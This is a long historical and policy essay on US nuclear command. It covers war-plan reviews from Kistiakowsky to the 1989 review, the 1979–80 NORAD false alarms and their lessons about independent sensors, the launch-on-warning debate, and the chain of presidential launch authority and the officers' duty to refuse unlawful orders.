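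The reviewers also lowered damage requirements that they judged too high. These requirements had led planners to aim four or more weapons at some underground command centers. Kistiakowsky had raised much the same objection in 1960.

Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. A former senior military officer told the Los Angeles Times that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for the review because American nuclear forces had "taken on a life of their own". General Lee Butler had pushed for reform while on the Joint Staff. But in Franklin Miller's account, on which Burr relies, civilians spent years overcoming military resistance. The unnamed officer and Miller each had reason to emphasize his own side's part.

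The two accounts are compatible. Officers may well have asked for the 1989 review, but civilians carried it out, and they already knew what to look for because Miller's group had been through the data. Cheney's willingness to spend time on the details also helped. Congress was cutting the defense budget, and a coming treaty with Moscow would reduce American weapons from 12,000 to about 9,000, so the planners would have had to drop some targets even without the review.

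Butler, who now directed the planners in Omaha, promised Congress that he would check "every single target" proposed for future plans, and every weapon proposed for it, against the president's directives. Some of the cuts were already in the plan by then, and others were due to follow on October 1. Within months the Soviet Union collapsed, and much of the new plan was out of date. By January 1992 Cheney had ordered a very small group of senior officials to examine the plans again, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

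### What the successful reviews had in common

Two efforts clearly changed what was in the plan. McNamara's, in 1961 and 1962, added options, but they were still large. Franklin Miller's group began the second in the mid-1980s, and the 1989 review continued it. The table compares these two efforts with the others.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | Power over the guidance | Did anyone check the next plan against it? |
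|---|---|---|---|
| Kistiakowsky, 1960 | Briefings and the plan itself | Could only advise a departing president | No |
| McNamara, 1961–62 | Briefings and planning figures | Yes, through the Joint Chiefs | Partly; he accepted five very large options |
| Kaysen, 1961 | Official papers on targets, forces and damage | Could only advise | No |
| Joint Staff, 1964 | Guidance and a study made with the planners | Could recommend changes | Not known |
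| Nixon, Kissinger and Foster, 1969–74 | Briefings with parts left out, and official studies | Yes | Not closely enough to get limited options |
| Carter, 1977–80 | Official studies | Yes | No |
| Miller's group and the 1989–91 review | Detailed targeting data | Yes, with the secretary's support | Yes; Butler also promised to check every target |

In both successful cases a secretary of defense backed the reviewers and took an interest in how the planners worked. That support gave the reviewers the power to change the guidance and the time to see a new plan through, both of which Kistiakowsky and Kaysen lacked. Kistiakowsky's findings were as good as most later ones, but he delivered them in the last weeks of an administration.

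Nixon and Carter had all the authority they needed to change the plan, but they did not get the changes they ordered. They issued new instructions and relied on the planners to report whether the plan followed them. Miller's group examined the data and found that the plan did not. An official with clearance and patience can check whether an option meant to spare cities does so by asking for the location of every aimpoint in it and plotting them on a map, which takes no great skill with computers.

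The successful reviewers also had help from officers. McNamara needed the Joint Chiefs to issue his guidance, and Butler helped the civilians of 1989, first from Washington and then from Omaha. A civilian team could find a bad target and order its removal, but the staff in Omaha would write all the later plans.

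## Judging a computer's report of an attack

Officers who receive a computer's report of an attack have minutes to decide whether the missiles on their screens exist, while the officials who reviewed the war plan had months or years to find its mistakes. American officers had to make this decision several times between October 1979 and June 1980. The government has since released many of its secret memos about those alarms, which are the best public record of how officers check a warning.

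### From a sensor to a conference call

In June 1980 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate the latest false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a system in which satellites detected the heat of a launch and ground radars tracked the missile minutes later.

The rule that both kinds of sensor should agree protects against anything that can fool only one of them. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). A satellite would not have confirmed that report, because the moon gives off no rocket flame. In 1975 a gas pipeline fire dazzled an American warning satellite over Siberia (Schaefer, *'Launch On Warning'*, 1981). Radar would not have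 confirmed an attack, because the fire produced no missile for it to track.

The data went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The others were Strategic Air Command in Omaha, the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's backup center in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, whose computers analyzed the data and passed on the results. If submarines attacked, an officer in Omaha could therefore compare two displays, one showing data from the sensors and the other showing NORAD's version.

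When a sensor picked up something ambiguous, the duty officers at the four posts discussed it in a missile display conference. NORAD's commander ended the conference by judging whether there was a threat to North America. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who could take first steps to protect the forces. The last stage, which had never been used, was a missile attack conference that would include the president.

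Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences in 18 months, almost seven a day, with 1,544 in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Officers held some of these because a sensor had picked up a natural source of heat, and others because someone had moved or adjusted a sensor. They held another 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference.

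So much practice made officers good at dismissing false reports, but it could also make them careless. In a November 1979 memo, later released by the National Security Archive, senior State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him.

One of the four serious incidents began at four in the morning on October 3, 1979, when the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that a West Coast radar had indicated a submarine-launched missile due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the secretary of defense, but he waited because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling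 out of orbit.

Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The phrase may have been less alarming than it sounded, because a radar could be working properly and still be tracking junk. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), officers reported their confidence in the system separately from NORAD's assessment of the threat.

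A Soviet land-based missile would have taken half an hour to arrive, and waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm the report would have used up some of that time. The table shows how little of the half hour the president might have had.

| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 25 to 30 left before impact |
| Northern radars detect the missiles | About 15 left before impact |
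| Officers judge the report | Less than 6 in November 1979, by the Pentagon's account |
| The president decides | 3 to 7, as Brzezinski understood it |
| American missiles launch and reach high altitude | About 7 after the decision |

The last figure comes from a 1975 study by the research organization RAND, published by the National Security Archive (2019). If officers waited for the northern radars and American missiles needed seven minutes to get away, eight minutes would remain for everything else. An assessment as fast as the one in November 1979 would leave the president about two minutes. Acting on the satellites alone would add at least ten minutes but would mean relying on one kind of sensor. A 1960s radar gave a total of three to seven minutes' warning of a missile launched from a submarine near the coast.

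### The test attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Its computers automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter that data for a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. His report is attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*.

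NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the warning was false, but within a minute officers in Omaha and at the Pentagon noticed that it did not match the data they were getting directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected no missiles or launches. Brown told Carter that a threat assessment conference had judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

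NORAD nevertheless sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Accounts differ on what happened to the nuclear forces. Brown said that none had gone on higher alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the launch centers for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, received a preliminary warning. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. The PBS account could fit with Brown's, since missile crews could have received a warning without an order to raise their alert, but Kimball's contradicts it. Brown had the best information, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

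The timing is also in doubt. The National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. If both times are right, the headquarters responsible for judging an attack still believed this one was real after the conference had dismissed it.

After four months of work, NORAD's commander wrote to the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, though newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive has released his letter.

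Brown assured Carter that this kind of error could not happen again, because nobody would connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But according to the Joint Chiefs, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days the following March. On March 5 a computer at a new radar site processed a simulated target as real. On March 6 an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and set a switch in the wrong position. This time the people involved had received 72 hours' notice of the test, a general was watching, and the command posts had an open telephone line. They recognized the mistake at once, and no forces moved.

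NORAD later built a separate test center for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The center let programmers test new software without using the live system, which by then had 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980 a small computer that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, which investigators blamed on a 46-cent chip.

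The fault was hard for NORAD to see. Its main computers had analyzed the sensor data correctly, and its own screens received the results by a different route. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the first sign of trouble came on May 28, when Strategic Air Command's screen in Omaha showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. NORAD began to investigate. At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on June 3, the Omaha screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Strategic Air Command still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft within two minutes and had them start the engines. It usually took this precaution even when the data were doubtful, because bombers on the ground would be easy to destroy.

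Six minutes after the first false display, Omaha's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed.

Duty officers doubted the warning almost from the start. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack and differed between command posts. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference triggered other procedures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and the bomber crews stood down a minute later.

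The duty officers' doubts may have taken longer to reach Brzezinski, the White House adviser who would wake the president. Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom told him that other sensors showed no launches. The National Security Archive first dated this to November 1979, but Kimball puts it on June 3, 1980, and the figure of 2,200 also looks more like an error caused by the faulty chip.

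On June 6 NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warning recurred. The program engineers had added to catch the error did not identify it right away. Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines again. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers handled this alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference.

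Brown told Carter that he now considered the situation "very serious". He worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one, though he was still confident that the United States would not attack on false information. He later told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

The format of the messages was a mistake, whatever happened to the chip. If a line check looks like an attack warning with the numbers set to zero, one wrong digit can turn it into a false warning. NORAD changed the format, added a display of its outgoing messages and wrote software to check them against the original data. Duty officers in Omaha were told that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the bomber crews.

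These repairs were sensible, but in 1985 GAO found that "false events have not stopped" and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands still did not process data identically.

### How close it came

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the false data correctly and many more steps would have been needed to start one. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because starting a bomber's engines is a reaction to a warning but a long way from sending the bomber to its target.

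However, the senators' evidence came from a fairly calm period. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that the alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Soviet missiles did set off one of the four threat assessment conferences. On March 15, 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles in training from near the Kuril Islands. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, officers would have seen false numbers on their screens while their sensors were detecting real launches.

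Soviet officers might also have seen the American precautions and responded with their own. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether such an alert could start a chain reaction between the two sides. An official said only that he hoped the Soviet system had safeguards as good as the American ones.

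Hart and Goldwater also noticed some confusion at the command posts after officers had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with garbled data. They recommended that one command continue to judge whether an attack was under way and that another respond to it. Everyone they asked agreed, although almost nobody had studied the question formally.

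### What a second alarm is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why the source of an alarm matters so much. Suppose the chance of an attack in any short period is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a sensor never misses an attack but gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without one.

In 100 million such periods there would be 1,000 attacks and about 100,000 false alarms. An officer who sees an alarm therefore has about a 1 percent chance (1,000 in 101,000) of facing a real attack. The sensor is right 99.9 percent of the time when there is no attack, but attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms are false.

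With a second sensor that is just as good and fails independently, every real attack sets off both, but only 1 in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms coincides with a false alarm from the second. That leaves 1,000 real attacks and about 100 false double alarms, so the chance of an attack when both sensors go off rises to about 91 percent.

If one faulty computer produces both alarms, the officer learns nothing new from the second, and the chance stays near 1 percent. Even a partial link between the alarms makes the second much weaker evidence, as the last row of the table shows.

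| What the officer sees | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1,000 | 100,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent alarms | 1,000 | 100 | About 91% |
| Two alarms from one faulty computer | 1,000 | 100,000 | About 1% |
| Two alarms, where one false alarm in ten also sets off the other | 1,000 | 10,000 | About 9% |

On June 3, 1980, screens at command posts in Omaha and the Pentagon showed incoming missiles, but both warnings came from the same small computer. Officers were lucky that it put 2s into the missile counts at random. If it had sent every command post the same believable number, officers might have mistaken the agreement for confirmation.

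Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft and missile company, had missed this possibility in an earlier study. They called the chance of matching false alarms from two systems that measure different things "infinitesimal". That may be true of a satellite and a radar, but it isn't true if the same computer or artificial intelligence program processes both sets of data.

When warning computers reported attacks in 1979 and 1980, officers relied mostly on whether other sensors had detected anything. Suppose that one sensor's alarms include 1,000 real attacks and 100,000 false alarms. A satellite that detects 99 of every 100 attacks would miss only 10 of the real ones, and it would detect nothing in almost all of the false alarms. If the satellite detects nothing, the chance of an attack therefore falls to about 1 in 10,000. This reasoning is safe only if the officers know that the satellite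 is working, because the enemy could have disabled it.

An alarm from the same equipment is more likely to be real during a crisis, because an attack is more likely. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000 before any alarm, a single alarm would raise it to about 50 percent. But that starting figure would be a guess, and a frightened official could easily guess too high. The rate of false alarms was also uncertain. NORAD kept no records of false reports from its computers and communications equipment until June 1980, and its spokesmen could only say there might be two or three a year.

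### How launch on warning entered the plan

The accuracy of a warning matters most if a president may fire missiles because of it. "Launch on warning" means firing in response to a warning, before the first enemy warhead lands. The Joint Chiefs defined "launch under attack" the same way during the Cold War, although Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, says the latter term had a stricter meaning for commanders with advance permission to fire.

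In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who advised Eisenhower, told him that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. Planners on the National Security Council staff were doubtful. A president could call back a bomber after a false alarm, but not a missile.

Robert McNamara reportedly rejected launch on warning outright. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, wanted warning satellites partly because they would make launch on warning possible. A witness to their meeting later recalled that McNamara was "furious" and said the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary of defense and Kennedy was president, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead. The story rests on one person's memory, but McNamara argued against launch on warning long after he left office. In August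 1962 he also refused to deploy the satellites, which he thought cost too much and duplicated other warning systems.

By 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command considered "fire on warning" the best military response to one kind of submarine attack on the missile fields, but also "politically unacceptable". Unreliable sensors were another obstacle. A White House analyst reported in 1969 that half of the first reports from one type of long-range radar were false. He thought the new infrared satellites might produce only one false alarm a year.

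Once those satellites were in orbit, the forces began preparing to launch on warning. Blair recalls practicing it "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974, well before the war plan had an option for it.

Carter's officials reconsidered launching under attack because they feared that more accurate Soviet missiles could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. A 1978 Pentagon study found that a believable threat to do so might help deter the Soviet Union. It also warned that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Such an option, using only Minuteman missiles, entered the SIOP on October 1, 1979. Two days later the radar on the West Coast mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a missile, and the Pentagon woke Odom.

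Odom wanted Brown to cancel the option. He argued that the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that American missile fields were under attack. He also believed the planners had given little thought to the targets, because many of the missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions could destroy many of the American warheads that followed. His memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

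Brown had argued for the ability to launch on warning since 1970, when he was a university president and a member of the American arms control delegation. He told Kissinger that if the United States could launch on "unambiguous" warning, an attack on its missile fields would be a "relatively risky and unattractive" choice for the Soviet Union. But he admitted that the tactic was not certain to work, and he did not necessarily want it as a fixed doctrine. While he was secretary of defense, the Pentagon treated the option as a temporary way to strengthen deterrence, not as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable.

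Carter's directive of July 1980 kept prepared options for launching vulnerable missiles on warning, but said doing so was not American policy. Reagan's 1981 directive said the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". It was still meant to leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what the United States would do. It also called for launching bombers on warning, because they could turn back.

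The option to launch under attack might not have worked. In 1981 Pentagon analysts considered an attack that began with missiles from submarines. In one scenario, three and a half minutes passed between the first missile leaving the water and strikes on the American command system. The analysts judged the chance of carrying out a launch under attack "extremely low". The Reagan administration spent heavily on better communications, partly for this reason. During the 1980s planners also added bombers and submarine missiles to the option, which made it one of the major attacks in the plan.

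### The dispute over launch on warning

Supporters say launch on warning is meant to make war less likely. Soviet leaders might be tempted to attack in a crisis if they believed they could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos, but they would have little to gain if they thought the silos might be empty when their warheads arrived. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on weapons, accepted that even elaborate safeguards would always leave some risk of error, but thought deterrence was worth that risk. The option also gives a president an alternative to waiting for hundreds of warheads to land.

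Opponents answer that the president can wait, because the submarines at sea could still retaliate even if a surprise attack destroyed most of the land-based missiles. The Soviet Union would therefore have little reason to attempt one. A mistaken launch would start the war that the missiles were supposed to prevent. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense and generally a hawk, warned in 1970 that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Officials are also most likely to believe a false alarm during such a crisis.

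The launch-on-warning option in the SIOP required an order from the president or an authorized successor. Some critics overstated the role of computers, as Schaefer did in 1981 when he wrote that launch on warning would leave the decision entirely to machines. Herbert York, a former Pentagon research director, made a better argument when he said that the system would need a "preprogrammed President". A person would still give the order, but would have almost no time to do anything except accept the computer's report. The same worry later led to a lawsuit against the government.

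Brown's argument for deterrence depends on what the enemy fears, so it would hold even if no president ever intended to launch on warning. In 1975 Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, said it was no disadvantage to seem irrational to the Soviets on this question. But the threat is believable only if crews are ready and the plan contains the option. The ready crews and the option would also be in place during a false alarm, and a president who had privately decided to wait might come under strong pressure to launch.

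The opponents have the stronger case as long as the submarines can survive an attack and receive orders. If they can't, a president who waits might lose the ability to respond. Better protection for the submarines and their communications would therefore do more to make waiting safe than another rule for judging a computer's report of an attack.

### The policy today

As a candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch". Barack Obama called for launch under attack to play a smaller role in planning. Neither president changed the posture that lets Minuteman missiles launch within minutes. The National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

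The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review took much the same position as Reagan's directive. It said the United States could launch during a nuclear attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could survive the first strike. Biden's guidance is still the latest known, so official policy allows the president to wait for the first warhead to land and assumes that waiting is possible. But the Cold War plan made no allowance for a president who waited, and the public cannot check whether today's plan does.

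## Giving the order, and who can refuse it

A president who decides to use nuclear weapons has to order others to launch them, because the briefcase that follows the president contains no launch button. Officers turn the decision into a coded message and crews act on it, so several people handle the order before a missile is launched. Whether any of them can act as a check depends on what they know and how much time they have.

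Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017 that everyone has only minutes if the military alerts the president to an attack, but there is time for questions if the president asks the military for a strike. The hearing, published as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), was the first on the subject by that committee or its House counterpart in 41 years.

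### From the conference to the crews

The president may consult advisers but does not have to. According to Knight-Boyle, the emergency conference that follows a warning of attack becomes a "nuclear decision conference" once the president wants to discuss strikes, and a senior officer at the Pentagon's command center runs it. Advisers who take part can argue against a strike, but the president can ignore them.

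In January 1962, John F. Kennedy asked in a memorandum whether he could order a strike by calling the Pentagon's war room without first consulting the secretary of defense or the Joint Chiefs, and what he would need to say. Rudesill (2021), in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, cites the memorandum as evidence that a president might bypass the top advisers. Allies have no veto either. In 1962 the United States told NATO that it intended to consult about nuclear use "if time permits", and presidents have refused to make any more binding promise.

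Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy official, told the senators that consultation was "automatic in the system". But Bruce Blair, the former missile launch officer, warned in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the procedure might let a president "railroad" commanders into a first strike. Both were predicting how the present system would work, because no president has used it to order an attack.

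The president then chooses an option. The briefcase holds a simplified list, which officials introduced after Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense to use quickly. A former military aide compared the list to a breakfast menu. If nothing on it fits, Strategic Command can prepare a small new strike. Planners and lawyers from Strategic Command, the secretary's office and the Joint Staff would review it. An unusual request would therefore involve far more people with reasons to ask questions than a choice from the list would.

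Next the president proves his or her identity with a code, and the command center turns the order into a message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that crews need. Officers could send it within a minute. Those officers and the commander of Strategic Command are the last people who would know enough about the situation to question the order.

Crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15.

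| Step | Who acts | Can they question, delay or refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The president, with any advisers the president includes | Advisers can object but have no veto |
| Choice of option | The president, with planners if a new option is needed | The commander can advise against it; preparing a new option takes time |
| Proof of identity | The president and command center officers | Officers must refuse if the code is wrong |
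| Transmission | Command center officers and Strategic Command | They can ask for an explanation and must refuse an unlawful order |
| Launch | Missile, submarine and bomber crews | They must refuse an invalid message but cannot judge the reasons for a valid one |

### What a correct code proves

The president's code is on a plastic card nicknamed the "biscuit". The code shows the command center that the caller is the president, or a successor who has taken over the president's powers, but it does not unlock anything.

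The president can prove his identity only if he has not lost the card that carries his codes. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from the trash. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months without anyone noticing. The greater danger of a lost card is probably that the president could not prove his identity in an emergency, since a thief would still have to convince the officers at the command center.

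General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told senators that an order must come from someone with the authority to give it and must comply with the law of armed conflict. Authentication establishes only that authority, so a correct code is no evidence that the president is sober, has understood the warning or has a lawful reason to attack.

In practice, a correct code also makes officers more likely to accept an order as lawful. Feaver testified that the military presumes that orders from a proper authority are legal. An officer who doubts an authenticated order therefore has to find a reason to stop it, and the president does not have to justify it to the officer.

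The codes that crews check likewise show only that the message came through the proper channel. Crews learn nothing about the conversation that led to it. Kehler, who spent much of his early career in missile launch centers, said he had "no way to know" there whether a target was legal and had relied on the people above him.

### Locks, pairs and votes

Truman kept the first bombs in civilian custody partly because anyone who held one could set it off. Coded locks, called permissive action links, began to solve this problem in the 1960s by preventing a weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. Feaver testified that the locks made weapons deployed near possible battlefields useless to a thief or to anyone else without authorization.

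Members of Congress pressed for the locks, and Feaver thinks they may have helped prevent a disaster. The dispute over the locks was part of a longer argument between civilian and military leaders about what he calls the "always/never dilemma". Weapons should always work when a president orders their use and never work otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it also stops a loyal crew from using the weapon if the code fails to arrive during an attack.

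This objection was strongest for submarines, which are hard to reach under water. Their crews kept the technical ability to launch without contact with national leaders until 1997, according to Knight-Boyle. That year the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to the submarine missile force. For about three decades after the first locks, the country therefore relied on the crews' discipline to prevent an unauthorized launch.

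Locks also depend on the rules for handling codes. Feaver warned of a "paradox of control" in which senior leaders impose restrictions that make a job too hard, and the people doing it find ways around them that the leaders may not know about. An inspector who confirms that every weapon has a lock still needs to find out who holds the codes and how crews would get them in a war.

A separate rule requires at least two people to act together. In a Minuteman missile squadron, five two-officer crews together control 50 missiles. Both members of a crew must turn their keys to cast a "vote" for launch, and two votes are enough, so one disloyal crew cannot launch the missiles alone. To stop a launch the president had ordered, at least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse, in separate bunkers and without knowing why the order had come.

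Locks and two-person rules protect well against a rogue officer but offer no protection against a rogue president, because the president's order includes the codes crews need to unlock the weapons. At the hearing, Senator Tom Udall pointed out that the president is the only person in the nuclear chain of command who can act alone.

### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

In 1974 and again in 2021, a senior official is said to have tried to add another person to the process because of worries about the president. The evidence is much better for 2021.

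In 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, reportedly became alarmed by Richard Nixon's behavior. Knight-Boyle writes that Schlesinger told military officials to seek approval from him or from Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, if Nixon ordered a launch. Rudesill writes that officers had to clear any such order with Schlesinger, and does not mention Kissinger. Knight-Boyle relies on a 2014 newspaper obituary and Rudesill on a 2017 magazine article. Neither cites a written instruction from 1974, and Rudesill calls the accounts second-hand.

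In another story, Nixon was drunk when he ordered a nuclear strike in 1969 after North Korea shot down an American spy plane. Kissinger supposedly persuaded the Joint Chiefs to do nothing until morning. The story reached print through a remark attributed to a CIA specialist, and Rudesill concedes that it may be apocryphal. Neither story establishes that an informal check worked.

In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reviewed the launch procedures with officers. He also called his Chinese counterpart around the end of Donald Trump's first term. Milley publicly defended the calls and the review before the House Armed Services Committee in September 2021, so the evidence for them does not depend on anonymous recollection.

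Exactly what Milley told the officers is less certain. Knight-Boyle writes that he advised them to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. In September 2021, The New York Times reported passages from a book that gave some readers the impression that no launch could go ahead without him. Trachtenberg (2021) objected in *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* that a chairman has no operational control over a launch. Milley agreed in his testimony that he was not in the chain of command.

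The public evidence better supports the account that Milley reminded officers to follow the usual procedure and include the chairman in the conference than the account that he told them to wait for his approval. Telling them to wait would have meant claiming a veto that the law does not give him.

Schlesinger's reported instruction had a firmer basis in one respect, because a secretary of defense has authority over the forces. But a secretary cannot overrule the president, and Knight-Boyle notes that officers would not have been obliged to follow either man's instruction. An officer who received a valid presidential order and someone else's request to wait would have had only minutes to choose between them. A reviewer told that "the chairman would stop it" should ask which written rule would allow him to.

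### The duty to refuse

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, and Kehler told the senators that this applies to orders to use nuclear weapons. To be lawful, an attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Kehler said he would have refused a president's order that did not meet these requirements.

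Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen if a commander said he was not ready to proceed. Kehler answered, "I do not know exactly." McKeon thought the president would tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to act. If the commander still refused, the president could replace the commander or the secretary, and the country would have "a real constitutional crisis".

Rudesill lists only three things an objecting official could do: try to change the president's mind, refuse or resign. The president could dismiss the official at once and look for someone willing to pass on the order. Congress or the cabinet could in theory remove the president, but that would take hours at least.

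Refusing is also risky for the officer. Disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years in prison in peacetime and the death penalty in wartime. An officer who refuses has to be right about the law, and the law may be unclear. Senator Todd Young, a former Marine, asked what standard an officer should use to decide that a strike was disproportionate. Neither McKeon nor Kehler could name one. McKeon said it would depend on the judgment of senior officers and their lawyers.

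Kehler later wrote that he knew of no case in the previous 50 years in which anyone had deliberately given American officers unlawful orders, but he knew of many in which lawyers had raised problems and commanders had resolved them before issuing an order. That is encouraging about ordinary operations, but it left him with no example of an officer refusing a determined president. He was also the only former head of Strategic Command at the hearing, and another commander might not be as firm.

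Some senators worried that the military would refuse orders too readily. Marco Rubio warned against "bunker lawyers" who might disobey any order they disliked. If an enemy came to believe that American crews would debate a retaliatory order, deterrence would suffer. This is a good argument for settling legal questions at the top of the chain of command, but the commander there still has to decide whether to refuse.

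Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the best response to an unexplained request would be to ask for more information. He would want to know whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. A question is easier to defend than a refusal and may be enough to stop an impulsive order. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, was not very worried about a president who calls without warning when there is no crisis. He was more concerned about one who becomes erratic during a war, when there would be an obvious reason to discuss nuclear weapons and officers would find it harder to object.

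### Have the lawyers already checked it?

Officers who receive an order for a prepared option will usually presume it is lawful, because lawyers reviewed the option when planners wrote it. Kehler told the senators that his legal advisers had taken part in every step of planning. Once an option was in the "playbook", he said, the legal issues had been "addressed and resolved".

The review is useful because lawyers with months to work can question a target near a hospital or ask for a smaller weapon, which nobody could do properly in ten minutes. But they have to imagine the circumstances of the strike they are judging. Senator Cory Booker asked Kehler in writing whether any further legal review would follow if a president chose a prepared option. Kehler replied that more legal discussion would be appropriate if the real situation was "completely different" from the one the planners had considered.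 He did not say who would have to start that discussion.

Whether a nuclear strike is proportionate depends on the situation in which it is ordered. Weaver gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. He considered it proportionate, provided that someone could demonstrate to a lawyer that it really would save those Americans. If a president ordered the same strike when no Russian attack was coming, it would still kill 7 million civilians but would no longer save 170 million people. The lawyers' approval of the original option would then be no defense of the new order.

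A false alarm would have the same effect without any bad intention. The president, the commander and the lawyers might all believe that the strike was saving lives when it was not. The legal check therefore depends on the warning system and on the planners' estimates of how much damage the strike would prevent.

Smaller changes can matter too, because the legal review relies on assumptions about where civilians are, how enemy forces are arranged and perhaps the weather, which affects fallout, Rudesill notes. Refugees might have moved into a target area since the lawyers approved the option. Rudesill found nothing in the public record that guarantees the president a lawyer when making the decision. Kehler said he had always had a lawyer beside him, but that was a commander's practice, and a president could bypass the commander.

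A nuclear option could comply fully with the law of armed conflict while the president still lacked the constitutional authority to start the war. A review of the targets cannot settle whether the president has that authority. McKeon argued that a first strike on a nuclear-armed country, with no attack under way or imminent, would need authorization from Congress. Feaver, who is not a lawyer, suggested that older United Nations resolutions might provide some legal basis for action against North Korea.

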